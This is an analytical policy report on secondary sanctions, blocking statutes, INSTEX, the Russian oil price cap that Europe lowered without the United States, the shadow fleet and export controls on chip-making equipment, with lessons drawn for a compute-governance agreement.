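Secondary sanctions threaten a foreign company's access to the American economy. The United States can decide who may use American banks, buy American goods or do business in America, even though it has no power under French law to stop a French company from investing in Iran. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021), a European company risked fines of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and loss of the right to export or re-export American goods. Individuals who broke the rules deliberately risked prison. The US Treasury could also add the company to its list of "specially designated nationals", which freezes a company's American assets and bars Americans from dealing with it. Foreign companies that trade with a listed company risk being listed themselves, so a listing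 can drive away the company's banks, insurers and suppliers around the world.

In July 2017 the French oil company Total signed a contract to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field with PetroChina, having pledged an initial $1 billion (The Energy Year, 2018). TotalEnergies' *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018), a statement issued a week after Trump's announcement, shows why the company could not stay. Total had spent less than €40 million on the project but had more than $10 billion invested in the United States. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of the company's financing, and American investors owned more than 30 per cent of its shares.

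Suppose the Iranian project was worth $1 billion to Total in profit, and American penalties would have cost it only the $10 billion. Leaving Iran would then have been the better choice if the chance of punishment was above 10 per cent. Total also stood to lose its American lenders, which would have affected its business everywhere and made that threshold much lower. Total said that it could meet its target for production growth without South Pars. With French and European support, it asked for an American waiver from secondary sanctions. It did not get one, and left the project.

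### A law against obeying American law

The EU already had a law for such cases, the Blocking Statute of 1996. On 7 August 2018, as the first American sanctions returned, the EU extended the statute to cover them. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the listed American laws, and foreign court rulings based on those laws have no effect in the EU. Companies can sue for damage caused by the sanctions and must report it to the European Commission within 30 days. The Commission can exempt a company if disobeying the American laws would seriously harm the company's interests or the EU's.

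European companies therefore had to break one law or the other, and the American penalties were far larger. Only a few EU countries had introduced penalties for breaching the statute, according to In Principle's legal commentary *US secondary sanctions*. A German company risked a fine of at most €500,000 by leaving Iran, while Total would have risked at least $10 billion by staying.

Companies could also stop trading without saying why. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, cancelled its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, before they expired. It gave no reason and did not ask the Commission for an exemption. About half of the group's turnover came from the United States. The bank sued, and a German court asked the EU's highest court what the statute required.

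The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021) summarises the court's ruling on the EU statute that bars companies from obeying certain American sanctions. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if it appears to be obeying those sanctions, it has to prove that it is not. This made the statute easier to enforce, because the customer seldom has access to evidence of the company's motives. But the court also held that judges may not make a company keep the contract if this would cause it disproportionate economic loss. They must weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of the loss. A company therefore has a better legal excuse for obeying American sanctions when the threatened penalty is more serious, although Telekom, the company in this case, had not requested an exemption, which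 could count against it.

National courts had already reached different conclusions. A court in Hamburg let a bank drop a logistics company because the statute did not oblige anyone to trade with Iran against their commercial interests. An Italian court stopped a bank from closing the account of a company with Iranian partners. A French court thought a bank had good reason to drop an exporter to Iran but should have given notice.

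The European Commission received only 28 reports of harm from the Iran sanctions between August 2018 and March 2021, but thought many more companies had been deterred. Banks caused much of the harm by blocking payments, delaying unrelated transfers and closing accounts, often when the customer's trading partner was not on the American sanctions list. A manufacturer willing to risk selling to Iran could still find that nobody would process the payment.

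In late 2021 the European Commission asked the public how well the statute worked. The *Summary of Results of the Open Public Consultation* (2021) reports that most of those who answered said it had failed to protect European companies. The 86 respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. Many wanted legal help in foreign courts, compensation for their costs, and restrictions on access to the EU market in response to the sanctions. Several wanted sectors such as finance, and payments in particular, exempted from the ban on compliance, which would have let banks obey the United States openly.

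### INSTEX and its single payment

Since banks were the obstacle, Britain, France and Germany founded a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to make trade possible without sending money between Europe and Iran. Seven other European states later bought shares. INSTEX worked by matching debts. Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian company buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm. The Italian company pays the German one through INSTEX, and INSTEX's Iranian counterpart arranges for the hospital to pay the farm.

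INSTEX could work only if Europe bought roughly as much from Iran as it sold. That balance disappeared in May 2019, when the United States cancelled the waivers that let some countries import Iranian oil, and European purchases ended. EU imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to about €0.7 billion in 2019, while exports fell from nearly €11 billion to about €4.5 billion. Even if INSTEX had handled all the remaining trade, imports could have paid for only about a sixth of exports, and European governments never arranged to supply the euros needed for the rest.

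In March 2020, INSTEX completed its only transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of medicine for blood disorders. In 2017, the EU and Iran had traded that much every 15 minutes on average. Its shareholders voted to dissolve INSTEX on 9 March 2023. The UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), a joint statement with France and Germany, says that Iran blocked every later proposal for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman replied that the Europeans had put in no money or long-term credit, according to the Financial Tribune.

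Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* mostly blames Europe for the failure of INSTEX. Its author helped propose the scheme, so he may be inclined to think it could have worked, but he gives convincing detail. At first, INSTEX was run by junior diplomats who knew little about trade with Iran, and officials in finance ministries and central banks resisted a project meant to blunt American sanctions. Iran also obstructed the scheme, though it had little reason to cooperate with a channel that could not pay for its oil. In 2021 INSTEX tried to become a bank with a French licence, but the attempt was halted early the next year.

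### How long Iran kept its side

Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for almost 14 months after the United States left. In May 2019, exactly a year after Trump announced the withdrawal, Iran gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links. It then abandoned the limits one at a time.

| Date | Iran's step | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the stockpile limit, then enriches to about 4.5% | 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67% |
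| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment there for 15 years |
| January 2020 | Stops observing the limit on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | About 5,000 in operation |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20% | 3.67% |
| February 2021 | Ends the additional inspections | Wide access for inspectors |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% | 3.67% |

The timing of Iran's first steps suggests that lost trade was the main reason for them. Iran took them about two months after European oil purchases ended, and offered to reverse them if the trade returned. The later steps are harder to attribute. The United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani two days before Iran's January 2020 announcement, and Iran moved to 60 per cent enrichment days after sabotage at its main enrichment plant. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian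 nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

The European parties had lifted nuclear-related sanctions under the deal, and they did not restore them until 2025. But in October 2023, when the deal required them to end their remaining nuclear and missile-related sanctions, they kept those in place, citing Iran's breaches. Even while the European parties kept their legal promises, doing so had little effect, because Iran had bargained for trade, which companies rather than governments had to provide.

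### Who could bring back UN sanctions

The remaining parties did much better at the United Nations. Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted in 2015 to endorse the deal, included a procedure called snapback. Any participant could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The earlier UN sanctions on Iran would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Permanent members could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, and a single participant could restore the sanctions alone.

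The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including Britain and France, objected that a state could not leave the deal and keep the rights that came with it. The Council's president took no further action. In September the United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, and almost every other government ignored the declaration.

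Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, started the same procedure on 28 August 2025. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but only four members voted for it. The sanctions returned a month after the three countries gave notice, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Russia and China called the move invalid.

The remaining members had denied the strongest state a legal power that three of them later used themselves. A compute agreement could copy this by stating that a party that leaves loses its vote and its right to start proceedings. But the 2020 refusal did not help trade with Iran. Although nearly the whole Council agreed that UN sanctions were not in force, European companies stayed away because the Council could not protect them from the US Treasury.

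### China's order of May 2026

China is better able to resist American sanctions and buys far more from Iran. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), a legal commentary, cites a US Treasury alert of 28 April 2026 that put China's share of Iran's petroleum exports at about 90 per cent. Four days earlier, the Treasury had sanctioned Hengli, a private company whose refinery can process about 400,000 barrels a day, for allegedly buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. Hengli denies ever trading with Iran.

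On 2 May China's Ministry of Commerce ordered companies not to recognise, enforce or observe the American sanctions on Hengli and four smaller refiners. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026), a newsletter article, explains the rules behind the order. They date from 2021 and draw on the EU's statute. Like the statute, they allow exemptions and require companies to report harm. A refiner can sue a bank, insurer or shipping company that drops it because of the sanctions.

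Even so, China seems to have avoided making its own banks defy the United States. In the days before the order, its financial regulator told the largest banks not to make new loans to the same five refiners or call in existing ones, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times (*China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*). Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Such an instruction would fit the past behaviour of China's big state banks, which have complied with American sanctions on Iran and North Korea to keep their access to dollars.

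Fortune (2026) notes that the private refiners can defy the United States more easily because they depend less on American finance and can pay in yuan. Sanctions had still made it harder for them to receive crude oil and had forced them to sell fuel under other names, according to the Straits Times' *China’s Commerce Ministry blocks US sanctions against five refineries*. Hengli cut its stake in its Singapore trading arm from 100 to 5 per cent and transferred the rest to Chinese local government bodies, though some traders doubted that this would reassure their partners.

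It is too early to say whether the order has kept other companies from dropping the refiners. The order cannot explain why China buys so much Iranian oil, because the trade was well established before it. It has not stopped American pressure either. In September the ministry was still protesting about sanctions on Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to lift sanctions on Chinese firms, citizens* (2026), and a new American law extended the sanctions on Iran. But the United States has been careful with the largest targets. *Petrol ticaretinde yaptırım çıkmazı* (Yıldız, 2026) reported in August that the United States had widened its oil sanctions but avoided direct sanctions on Chinese banks, amid concern that China would retaliate economically.

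### What would make a company follow its own government

A blocking law penalizes companies for obeying American sanctions, but it does not reduce what they stand to lose by defying them. The EU could have introduced much larger fines, but a fine big enough to keep Total in Iran would have threatened the company as seriously as the American sanctions did. Compensation would have been fairer, but to be convincing it would have had to cover the possible loss of more than $10 billion of American business, and a payment from the French treasury would not have replaced Total's American lenders.

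A government can avoid much of this cost by giving the work to a company with little to lose in the United States. China protected its larger banks by sending Iranian transactions through the Bank of Kunlun. The United States sanctioned Kunlun, but the larger banks kept their access to dollars. INSTEX might have done something similar for Europe if governments had founded it as a bank and given it enough euros. This approach works for payments because almost any bank can make them. It would not help a coalition withhold EUV lithography machines, because only ASML makes them and the coalition could not replace it with a company less exposed to the United States.

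The Dutch government could stop ASML from exporting more easily than other governments could keep Total in Iran. A company that is pressed to trade can always find a commercial reason to stop, but a government can block an export by refusing a licence and having customs officers stop the shipment. An export ban therefore depends much less on the company's motives or willingness to take risks. ASML could still suffer if the United States retaliated, so the Dutch government would need either to share the loss or to have a credible way of deterring retaliation, as China appears to have for its banks.

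## The Russian oil price cap after Europe lowered it alone

In 2025 the EU and Britain lowered the price above which their companies may not ship or insure Russian oil, while the United States kept the old limit. Europe did not control the oil, but it had a large share of a service that most oil exporters need. Stopping companies from serving much of Russia's oil trade was an easier task than making them trade with Iran, which European governments had failed to do in 2018.

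### How the cap uses insurance

A coalition of the G7 countries, the EU and Australia introduced the cap in December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Under the rule, set out in the UK government's *UK tightens Oil Price Cap in blow to Putin's war machine*, companies in the coalition may not ship, insure or otherwise service Russian crude oil sold for more than the cap, which began at $60 a barrel. Refined products have separate caps, of $100 for diesel and petrol and $45 for cheaper products such as fuel oil. The coalition wanted Russia to earn less but keep exporting, because a full embargo could have upset the world oil market, according to Schuler (2026), in *EU and UK Lower Russian Oil Price Cap*.

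The cap works mainly through protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance, which pays when a ship spills oil, injures its crew or damages property. Ports normally expect ships to have it, and Western firms, especially British ones, have long dominated the business. Liboreiro's *Can the EU lower the price cap on Russian oil* explains that the coalition used this dominance to influence sales to countries that never joined it, such as India.

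Suppose an Indian refinery will pay $70 a barrel. Russia can sell at the $60 cap and use a Western-insured tanker, or sell at $70 and use ships and insurance from outside the coalition. If the outside service costs $4 a barrel more, Russia will choose it and lose only $4. The cap therefore costs Russia either the gap between the market price and the cap or the extra cost of avoiding the coalition's services, whichever is smaller. Lowering the cap to $47.60 would not change Russia's loss on this cargo, because Russia is already avoiding those services. It could still raise Russia's costs by pushing more cargoes onto the same outside ships and making them more expensive.

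Russia spent months assembling what is now known as the shadow fleet, mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, before the cap took effect. Liboreiro reports that Urals, Russia's main export crude, stayed above $60 a barrel and often passed $70. Old tankers and new insurance policies are much easier to find than a second maker of EUV machines.

### Two caps

By spring 2025 oil prices had fallen and Urals mostly sold for less than the $60 cap, so the cap no longer constrained it. On 18 July the EU and Britain announced a cap of $47.60, which took effect at the start of September. Canada and Japan adopted it too. The EU also introduced a formula that resets its cap every six months to about 15 per cent below the average Urals price over a 22-week period. In February 2026 the first reset lowered the cap to $44.10, and Britain did the same. By April Canada had also lowered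 its cap to $44.10, while Japan's was still $47.60 and the United States' was still $60.

Many analysts had doubted that a lower cap could work without the United States. S&P Global's *US unlikely to back lower Russian oil price cap, but options remain* (2025) reports that Clayton Seigle of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued it would lack enforcement and deterrence. Petras Katinas of the Finnish Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) told Liboreiro that it might be "largely symbolic", partly because different caps would confuse shipping companies. Others expected some effect. Elisabetta Cornago of the Centre for European Reform thought a European cap would add a constraint, though a looser one than a joint cap. Rachel Ziemba, an adviser at the consultancy Horizon Engage, said it could partly work if the EU fined companies that broke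 it and stopped transfers of old tankers.

The tanker operator Hafnia told S&P Global (2025) that most Western operators would probably obey the lower cap, because they needed insurance and most protection and indemnity (P&I) insurers are in Europe. Windward, a consultancy, predicted that Greek tankers, the largest European group in the trade, would soon carry almost no Russian crude.

### What prices and ships show

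S&P Global, a market-data company, estimates how much Russian seaborne crude leaves on tankers linked to the coalition. It counts a ship if it is owned or operated by a company in the G7, the EU, Australia, Switzerland or Norway, flies one of their flags, or has Western protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance. The 2024 figures come from *G7 crude tankers return to Russia*, in which Hellenic Shipping News republished an S&P Global report.

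| Month | Average Urals price | EU and British cap | American cap | Share on coalition-linked tankers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $60.83 | $60 | $60 | 16.2% |
| August 2025 | $56.21 | $60 | $60 | 23.1% |
| September 2025 | $56.54 | $47.60 | $60 | 31.2% |
| October 2025 | $52.41 | $47.60 | $60 | 27.5% |
| November 2025 | $49.49 | $47.60 | $60 | 24.4% |
| February 2026 | $39.17 | $44.10 | $60 | 29.2% |
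| March 2026 | $71.25 | $44.10 | Waived from mid-month for oil at sea | 20.3% |
| April 2026 | $90.40 | $44.10 | Waived for most of the month | 29.4% |
| May 2026 | $86.55 | $44.10 | Waived | 33.2% |
| July 2026 | $52.93 | $44.10 | $60 | 36.2% |

At first, shipping companies seemed to take the lower cap seriously. The share of Russian crude carried by coalition-linked tankers fell from 37.3 per cent in July 2025 to 23.1 per cent in August, before the new cap took effect. Greek owners led the withdrawal, according to S&P Global's *Greek tankers lead G7 exodus from Russia as EU lowers price cap* (2025). The price of shipping a tonne of crude from the Baltic to India rose from $56 to $60, or by roughly 55 cents a barrel.

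Coalition-linked ships then returned, and their share rose to 31.2 per cent in September, when Urals was about $9 above the European cap. *Russia using G7 tankers to boost crude exports, despite lower price cap* (Lin, 2025) quotes a broker who said of the cap that owners were "getting around it". Some of these voyages were legal, because Britain and the EU gave companies 45 days to complete contracts signed under the old cap. But that period ended in mid-October, and Greek tankers still carried more that month than in September, 23.3 million barrels compared with 19.1 million.

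Owners could also make a sale look legal. S&P Global's *G7 tankers start to withdraw from Russian crude trades amid tighter sanctions* (2025) explains that Russian exporters usually quote Indian and Chinese buyers a price that includes shipping. Suppose a cargo sells for $60 a barrel delivered and shipping costs $7. The oil itself cost $53, which is above the cap, so a European tanker may not carry it. If the papers put shipping at $13, the oil appears to cost $47 and the voyage appears to comply.

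The comparison with September 2024 suggests that owners paid more attention to the American cap than to the European one. That month, Urals averaged 83 cents above the cap the whole coalition shared, and the coalition-linked share was 16.2 per cent. A year later, Urals was far above the European cap but below the American one, and the share was almost twice as high. The 45-day allowance explains part of the difference, so the comparison is not conclusive.

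Prices also moved little in the first two months. The discount on Urals crude compared with Brent, the international benchmark, averaged $11.64 a barrel in August 2025, the smallest since the invasion, and $12.34 in October. If the lower cap had made Russian oil much harder to ship, the discount should have grown by more than 70 cents.

None of these series is exact. For August 2025, CREA (2025) puts the share of Russian crude on coalition-linked tankers at 36 per cent rather than 23, and the average price of Urals at $63.40, about $7 above S&P Global's figure. The direction over the following year is clearer. Ships insured by the International Group, the main association of P&I insurers, carried 21 per cent of Russia's crude in August 2025, according to the KSE Institute (2025), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, and 32 per cent in July 2026 (KSE Institute, 2026). The same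 insurers covered about four fifths of Russia's refined products in both months. In August 2025 nearly all those products sold for less than their caps, so these ships could carry them legally.

### The shadow fleet

S&P Global counted 591 tankers in April 2024 that had broken sanctions or were likely to, and 940 in May 2025. By the end of June 2026 the total was 2,083, according to Lin (2026). Russia's own fleet probably grew much less, because these totals include ships that carry oil from other sanctioned countries, and the latest one also includes ships merely suspected of breaking sanctions. The KSE Institute counted only loaded shadow tankers that left Russian ports and took part in ship-to-ship transfers. It found 155 in August 2025 and 154 in July 2026, though the proportion over 15 years old rose from 86 to 93 per cent.

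Many of these tankers came from inside the coalition. A Brookings study cited by S&P Global found that European owners supplied 41 per cent of those that joined the fleet between February 2022 and March 2025. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported in *Görög hajómágnások milliárdokat kerestek az orosz árnyékflotta kiépítésén* that Greek owners sold 55 per cent of the used tankers that went from the EU and the United States to Russia, for an estimated $5 billion. The coalition restricted a service while its companies sold Russia the means to replace it. A ban on supplying chips would have the same weakness if members still sold the equipment to make them.

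European governments have made the shadow fleet more expensive to run by blacklisting hundreds of ships and persuading African countries to remove others from their registers. Russia has responded by putting more tankers under its own flag. Russian-flagged tankers carried 6 per cent of the shadow fleet's oil in October 2025 (20 ships) and 47 per cent a year later (62 ships). Swedish and Finnish officials told the Kyiv Independent that a Russian flag can affect the decision to intercept a ship (*Spain resumes Russian LNG purchases ahead of key deadline, new report reveals*, 2026). The officials count it as a success if Russia has to pay for naval escorts, and they do not necessarily aim to stop every tanker.

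### American sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil

The price of Urals crude fell below the European cap at the end of 2025, but the cap was probably not the main reason. In October the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and gave their customers until 21 November to finish existing contracts. Britain and the EU also sanctioned them that month. The American sanctions worried buyers most because they threatened foreign companies' access to dollars, as American sanctions on Iran had.

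The price of Russian oil fell around the American deadline. Urals went from $52.13 on 17 November to $46.94 on 21 November and $39.16 on 4 December, according to Lin's *G7 tankers shun Russian oil amid tighter sanctions* (2025). Some of this may reflect a wider fall in oil prices, but Russia also exported less oil and deliveries slowed. The two companies' seaborne exports fell from an average of 1.9 million barrels a day during the year to 1 million a day in the last week of November. S&P Global found that Russia's total seaborne crude exports fell by 17 per cent that month and exports to India by 57 per cent. Tankers from Russia's Pacific coast took more than 12 days to deliver to China, up from eight in August, according to Energy Connects' *Russia's Surging Oil Exports Stuck at Sea as Curbs Slow Delivery*.

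The American sanctions also helped to lower the European cap. The EU's formula follows the market price, so the fall in Urals at the end of the year contributed to the reduction to $44.10. For several weeks the cap restricted almost nothing, because Urals mostly sold for less than $40 and European tankers could legally carry it. Yet the coalition-linked share fell to 23 per cent in January. Lin (2026) attributes this partly to better-paid work elsewhere, after the United States took control of Venezuela's oil exports and moved them from the shadow fleet to mainstream tankers. A low share can therefore mean that tanker owners found more profitable work rather than that the cap deterred them.

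Russia had begun to adapt before the American deadline. Three new trading companies shipped about 1 million barrels a day in October 2025. By May 2026, four Russian producers under American sanctions, including Rosneft and Lukoil, exported 6 per cent of Russia's crude in their own names. One trader in the United Arab Emirates handled 37 per cent in June. Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026) reports CREA's finding that crude exports in the fourth year of the war were 6 per cent above their pre-invasion volume but earned less because of discounts.

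### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026, war broke out between the United States and Iran. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil usually passes. The average price of Urals crude rose from $39 a barrel in February to $71 in March and $90 in April.

The United States prioritized getting more oil on the market over putting pressure on Russia. In mid-March it issued a 30-day waiver for Russian oil already at sea, followed by others on 17 April and 18 May. *G7 tankers support high Russian crude exports amid US sanctions exemption* (Lin, 2026) reports that the waivers suspended the $60 limit and let blacklisted tankers deliver their cargoes. The EU did not adopt a similar measure.

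In March the share of coalition-linked tankers fell from 29.2 to 20.3 per cent, as one would expect if the European cap were working. *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap* (Lin, 2026) attributed the fall to the rise in price. The tankers returned over the next two months, although Urals was then about twice the European cap. In May Greek companies loaded 804,000 barrels a day, more than companies from any other country.

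Inflated shipping costs cannot easily explain these voyages. The market rate for a voyage from the Black Sea to India was about $10 a barrel, so oil worth $86.55 would have cost about $97 delivered. For the documents to show an oil price of $44.10, shipping would have to be listed at more than $50 a barrel. The Union of Greek Shipowners says its members do not carry oil outside the cap. Some cargoes may have sold for less than the market price, but it is hard to believe that so many sold for half of it.

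The simplest explanation is that owners felt safe once the United States had suspended its own limit, even though European law had not changed. That supports Seigle's prediction about deterrence. But European governments were also sending mixed signals during the fuel shortage, so the American waivers may not fully explain the owners' confidence.

Britain tightened its measures in March, when it authorised its forces to stop sanctioned tankers in British waters. It relaxed them in May, when it licensed imports of diesel and jet fuel that refineries in countries such as India and Turkey had made from Russian crude. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine ally Britain eases new sanctions on Russian oil* reports that the licence had no end date but that the government promised regular reviews. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said he was phasing in a new ban, not lifting an old one. The licence did not alter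 the price cap, but it showed that even one of Ukraine's firmest supporters would postpone a restriction when fuel became expensive at home.

By early August Lin was again describing $60 as the American limit. Urals had fallen to an average of $52.93 in July, below that limit but well above Europe's. The coalition-linked share reached 36.2 per cent that month, its highest in a year.

### Greece, unanimity and the frozen cap

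EU law set the cap by a formula that followed market prices, so high oil prices would have raised it to $58 at the July 2026 reset, according to Euronews' *EU countries rush to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026). The European Commission proposed in June to freeze the cap instead. Changing EU sanctions requires the agreement of all 27 member states, so any one of them could have let the cap rise by withholding consent.

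Greece had the most to gain from this rule, since its companies own the largest tanker fleet in the EU. Greece won an exemption that lets shipping firms keep carrying Russian liquefied natural gas from the Arctic to countries outside the EU. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* reports that diplomats called this the final hurdle. On 23 July the member states froze the cap at $44.10 for a year.

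Sources disagree about the size of the concession. S&P Global's *EU loosens third-country Russian LNG ban, extends oil price cap in sanctions* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the exemption lasts 12 months and limits quantities to their 2025 level. CREA's *July 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) calculates that the exemption would let one Greek company, Dynagas, redirect up to 7.4 million tonnes of LNG after the EU's import ban begins in January 2027, about four times what EU companies carried on such routes in 2025.

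The EU lowered the cap without Washington, even though all 27 members had to agree. Liboreiro had thought this highly unlikely unless the US promised to follow, and expected Hungary in particular to object, but the members agreed within weeks. The unanimity rule did make each later step harder. The Commission also wanted to ban all shipping and insurance services for Russian crude, whatever its price, but weakened the plan pending action by the other G7 countries. In November it proposed banning every tanker insured in Russia, a step that again needs all 27 votes.

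The EU could have reduced Greece's bargaining power by keeping the cap unchanged unless all members agreed to raise it. The designers of a compute agreement could likewise make its limits continue unless all members agree to weaken them. If the limits instead expire or loosen automatically, any member can demand concessions in return for keeping them.

### The Commission's own verdict

Freezing the cap did not keep Russia's income down. In October 2026 Urals crude averaged $101.70 a barrel, more than twice the cap, according to CREA figures in the Free Press Journal's *India Becomes Second-Largest Buyer Of Russian Fossil Fuels In October*. Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuel exports, the most since December 2022. In January, before the war in Iran, it had earned €464 million a day.

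Greek tankers finally cut back that month, but apparently for other reasons. They carried 8.3 million barrels of Russian crude, less than half of September's total, and the coalition-linked share fell to 24.2 per cent. Kommersant's *Танкеры меняют флаги* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, attributes this to better pay in the Middle East and attacks on shipping in the Black Sea, where war-risk insurance had reached $5 a barrel.

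On 24 November the European Commission sent member states a 21-page assessment of the cap. The assessment is known through press reports, chiefly *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline* (2026) in the Kyiv Independent, which obtained a copy. The Commission found that Russia had earned $102 billion from crude exports between January and September, more than the $101 billion it earned in all of 2025. Monthly revenue rose from $6 billion in February to $11.3 billion in March and, after a dip in the summer, reached $14.5 billion in September. The Commission blamed the rise on the crisis in the Middle East and noted that the United States had not tightened its cap when the others did.

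The Commission also defended the cap, estimating that without it Russia would have earned another $30 billion from seaborne crude exports, and another $10–15 billion from refined products since March. Because the Commission had proposed the cap and wanted to extend it, these estimates need an outside check.

If the $30 billion also refers to March–September, it is very large. Russia exported roughly 4 million barrels of crude a day by sea, or about 860 million over those seven months, so the cap would have cost it about $35 a barrel. The entire discount on Urals in November 2025, including the effect of American sanctions, was $14. Gândul's *Veniturile Rusiei din petrol și gaze au atins cel mai mare nivel* (2026) reports CREA's estimate that Russia earned an extra $35.9 billion from seaborne exports in the first six months of the crisis. The Commission's figures imply that this windfall would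 have been more than twice as large without the cap, which is hard to believe when coalition-linked ships were carrying about a third of the crude at prices far above the cap. If the $30 billion instead covers the whole period since December 2022, it comes to about $6 a barrel, which is much more plausible.

The Commission also estimates, more believably, that Russia has probably spent more than $10 billion building the shadow fleet. Russia spent most of that before Europe decided to go below $60, so it is better evidence of the joint cap's effect than of the lower cap's.

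Falling tax receipts do not show that the lower cap worked either. 24tv.ua's *Європі загрожує катастрофа через "тіньовий флот" Росії* (2026) reports that Russia's tax revenue from oil and gas production fell by 17 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, but attributes the fall to supply disruptions, Ukrainian attacks on refineries and a stronger rouble. The Commission reported that drone attacks had helped to cut seaborne exports of refined products by a third, which is a larger and more visible effect than any that lowering the cap from $60 to $44.10 has had on crude.

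## Export controls on chip-making equipment

Washington and its partners also disagree about how strictly to control the machines that make advanced chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023. These controls are a denial rule, like the American ban on selling China the best AI chips. Washington has already loosened some of its rules on finished chips, which raises the question of whether its partners could keep controlling the machines if Washington stopped.

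A chip factory, or fab, uses lithography machines to print circuits, deposition machines to lay down thin films, and etching machines to cut patterns into the films. ASML has a monopoly on EUV lithography and also makes most of the older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these older machines are immersion machines, which shine the light through a layer of water to print finer lines. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition.

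### How three governments came to restrict sales

The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X that wants to leave such matters to the president, gives one account of how this began. In that account, a machine bound for a Chinese customer contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and the machine did not ship.

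On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced much broader rules restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese fab make advanced chips, even if the work involved only foreign goods. An American official admitted to Reuters that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

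The Netherlands and Japan announced in March 2023 that they would add controls, reportedly under a deal with Washington. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands for the more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. They imported $5 billion of chip-making equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Some of that increase may have been ordinary growth, but the companies had months of warning and good reason to order early.

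| ASML product or service | Restriction on China |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | Dutch ban since 2019 |
| Immersion machines, NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence since September 2023 |
| Immersion machines, NXT:1970i and 1980i | American licence from October 2023 for some advanced fabs; Dutch licence since September 2024 |
| Servicing of machines in advanced fabs | No Dutch ban, although the United States bans its own toolmakers from such work |

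The two older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, caused the most friction. In October 2023 Washington began to restrict them without Dutch agreement, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, while ASML struggled with two separate licensing systems. Meanwhile, the Dutch government was tightening its own system. It partly revoked a licence for two newer models, which affected a few Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). In September 2024 it added the two older machines to its national list. ASML then had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*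 (2024).

Servicing is the largest remaining gap in the controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Both companies keep engineers at the fabs full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. In July 2024, van Gerven wrote in the trade publication Bits&Chips that the Biden administration was reportedly threatening to extend American law to this work if allied governments did not restrict it themselves.

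### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The threat involved the foreign direct product rule, under which a good made abroad can need an American licence because American technology helped to produce it. The United States used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to AI chips for China in 2022, since most of the factories that make these chips are outside the United States but use American tools.

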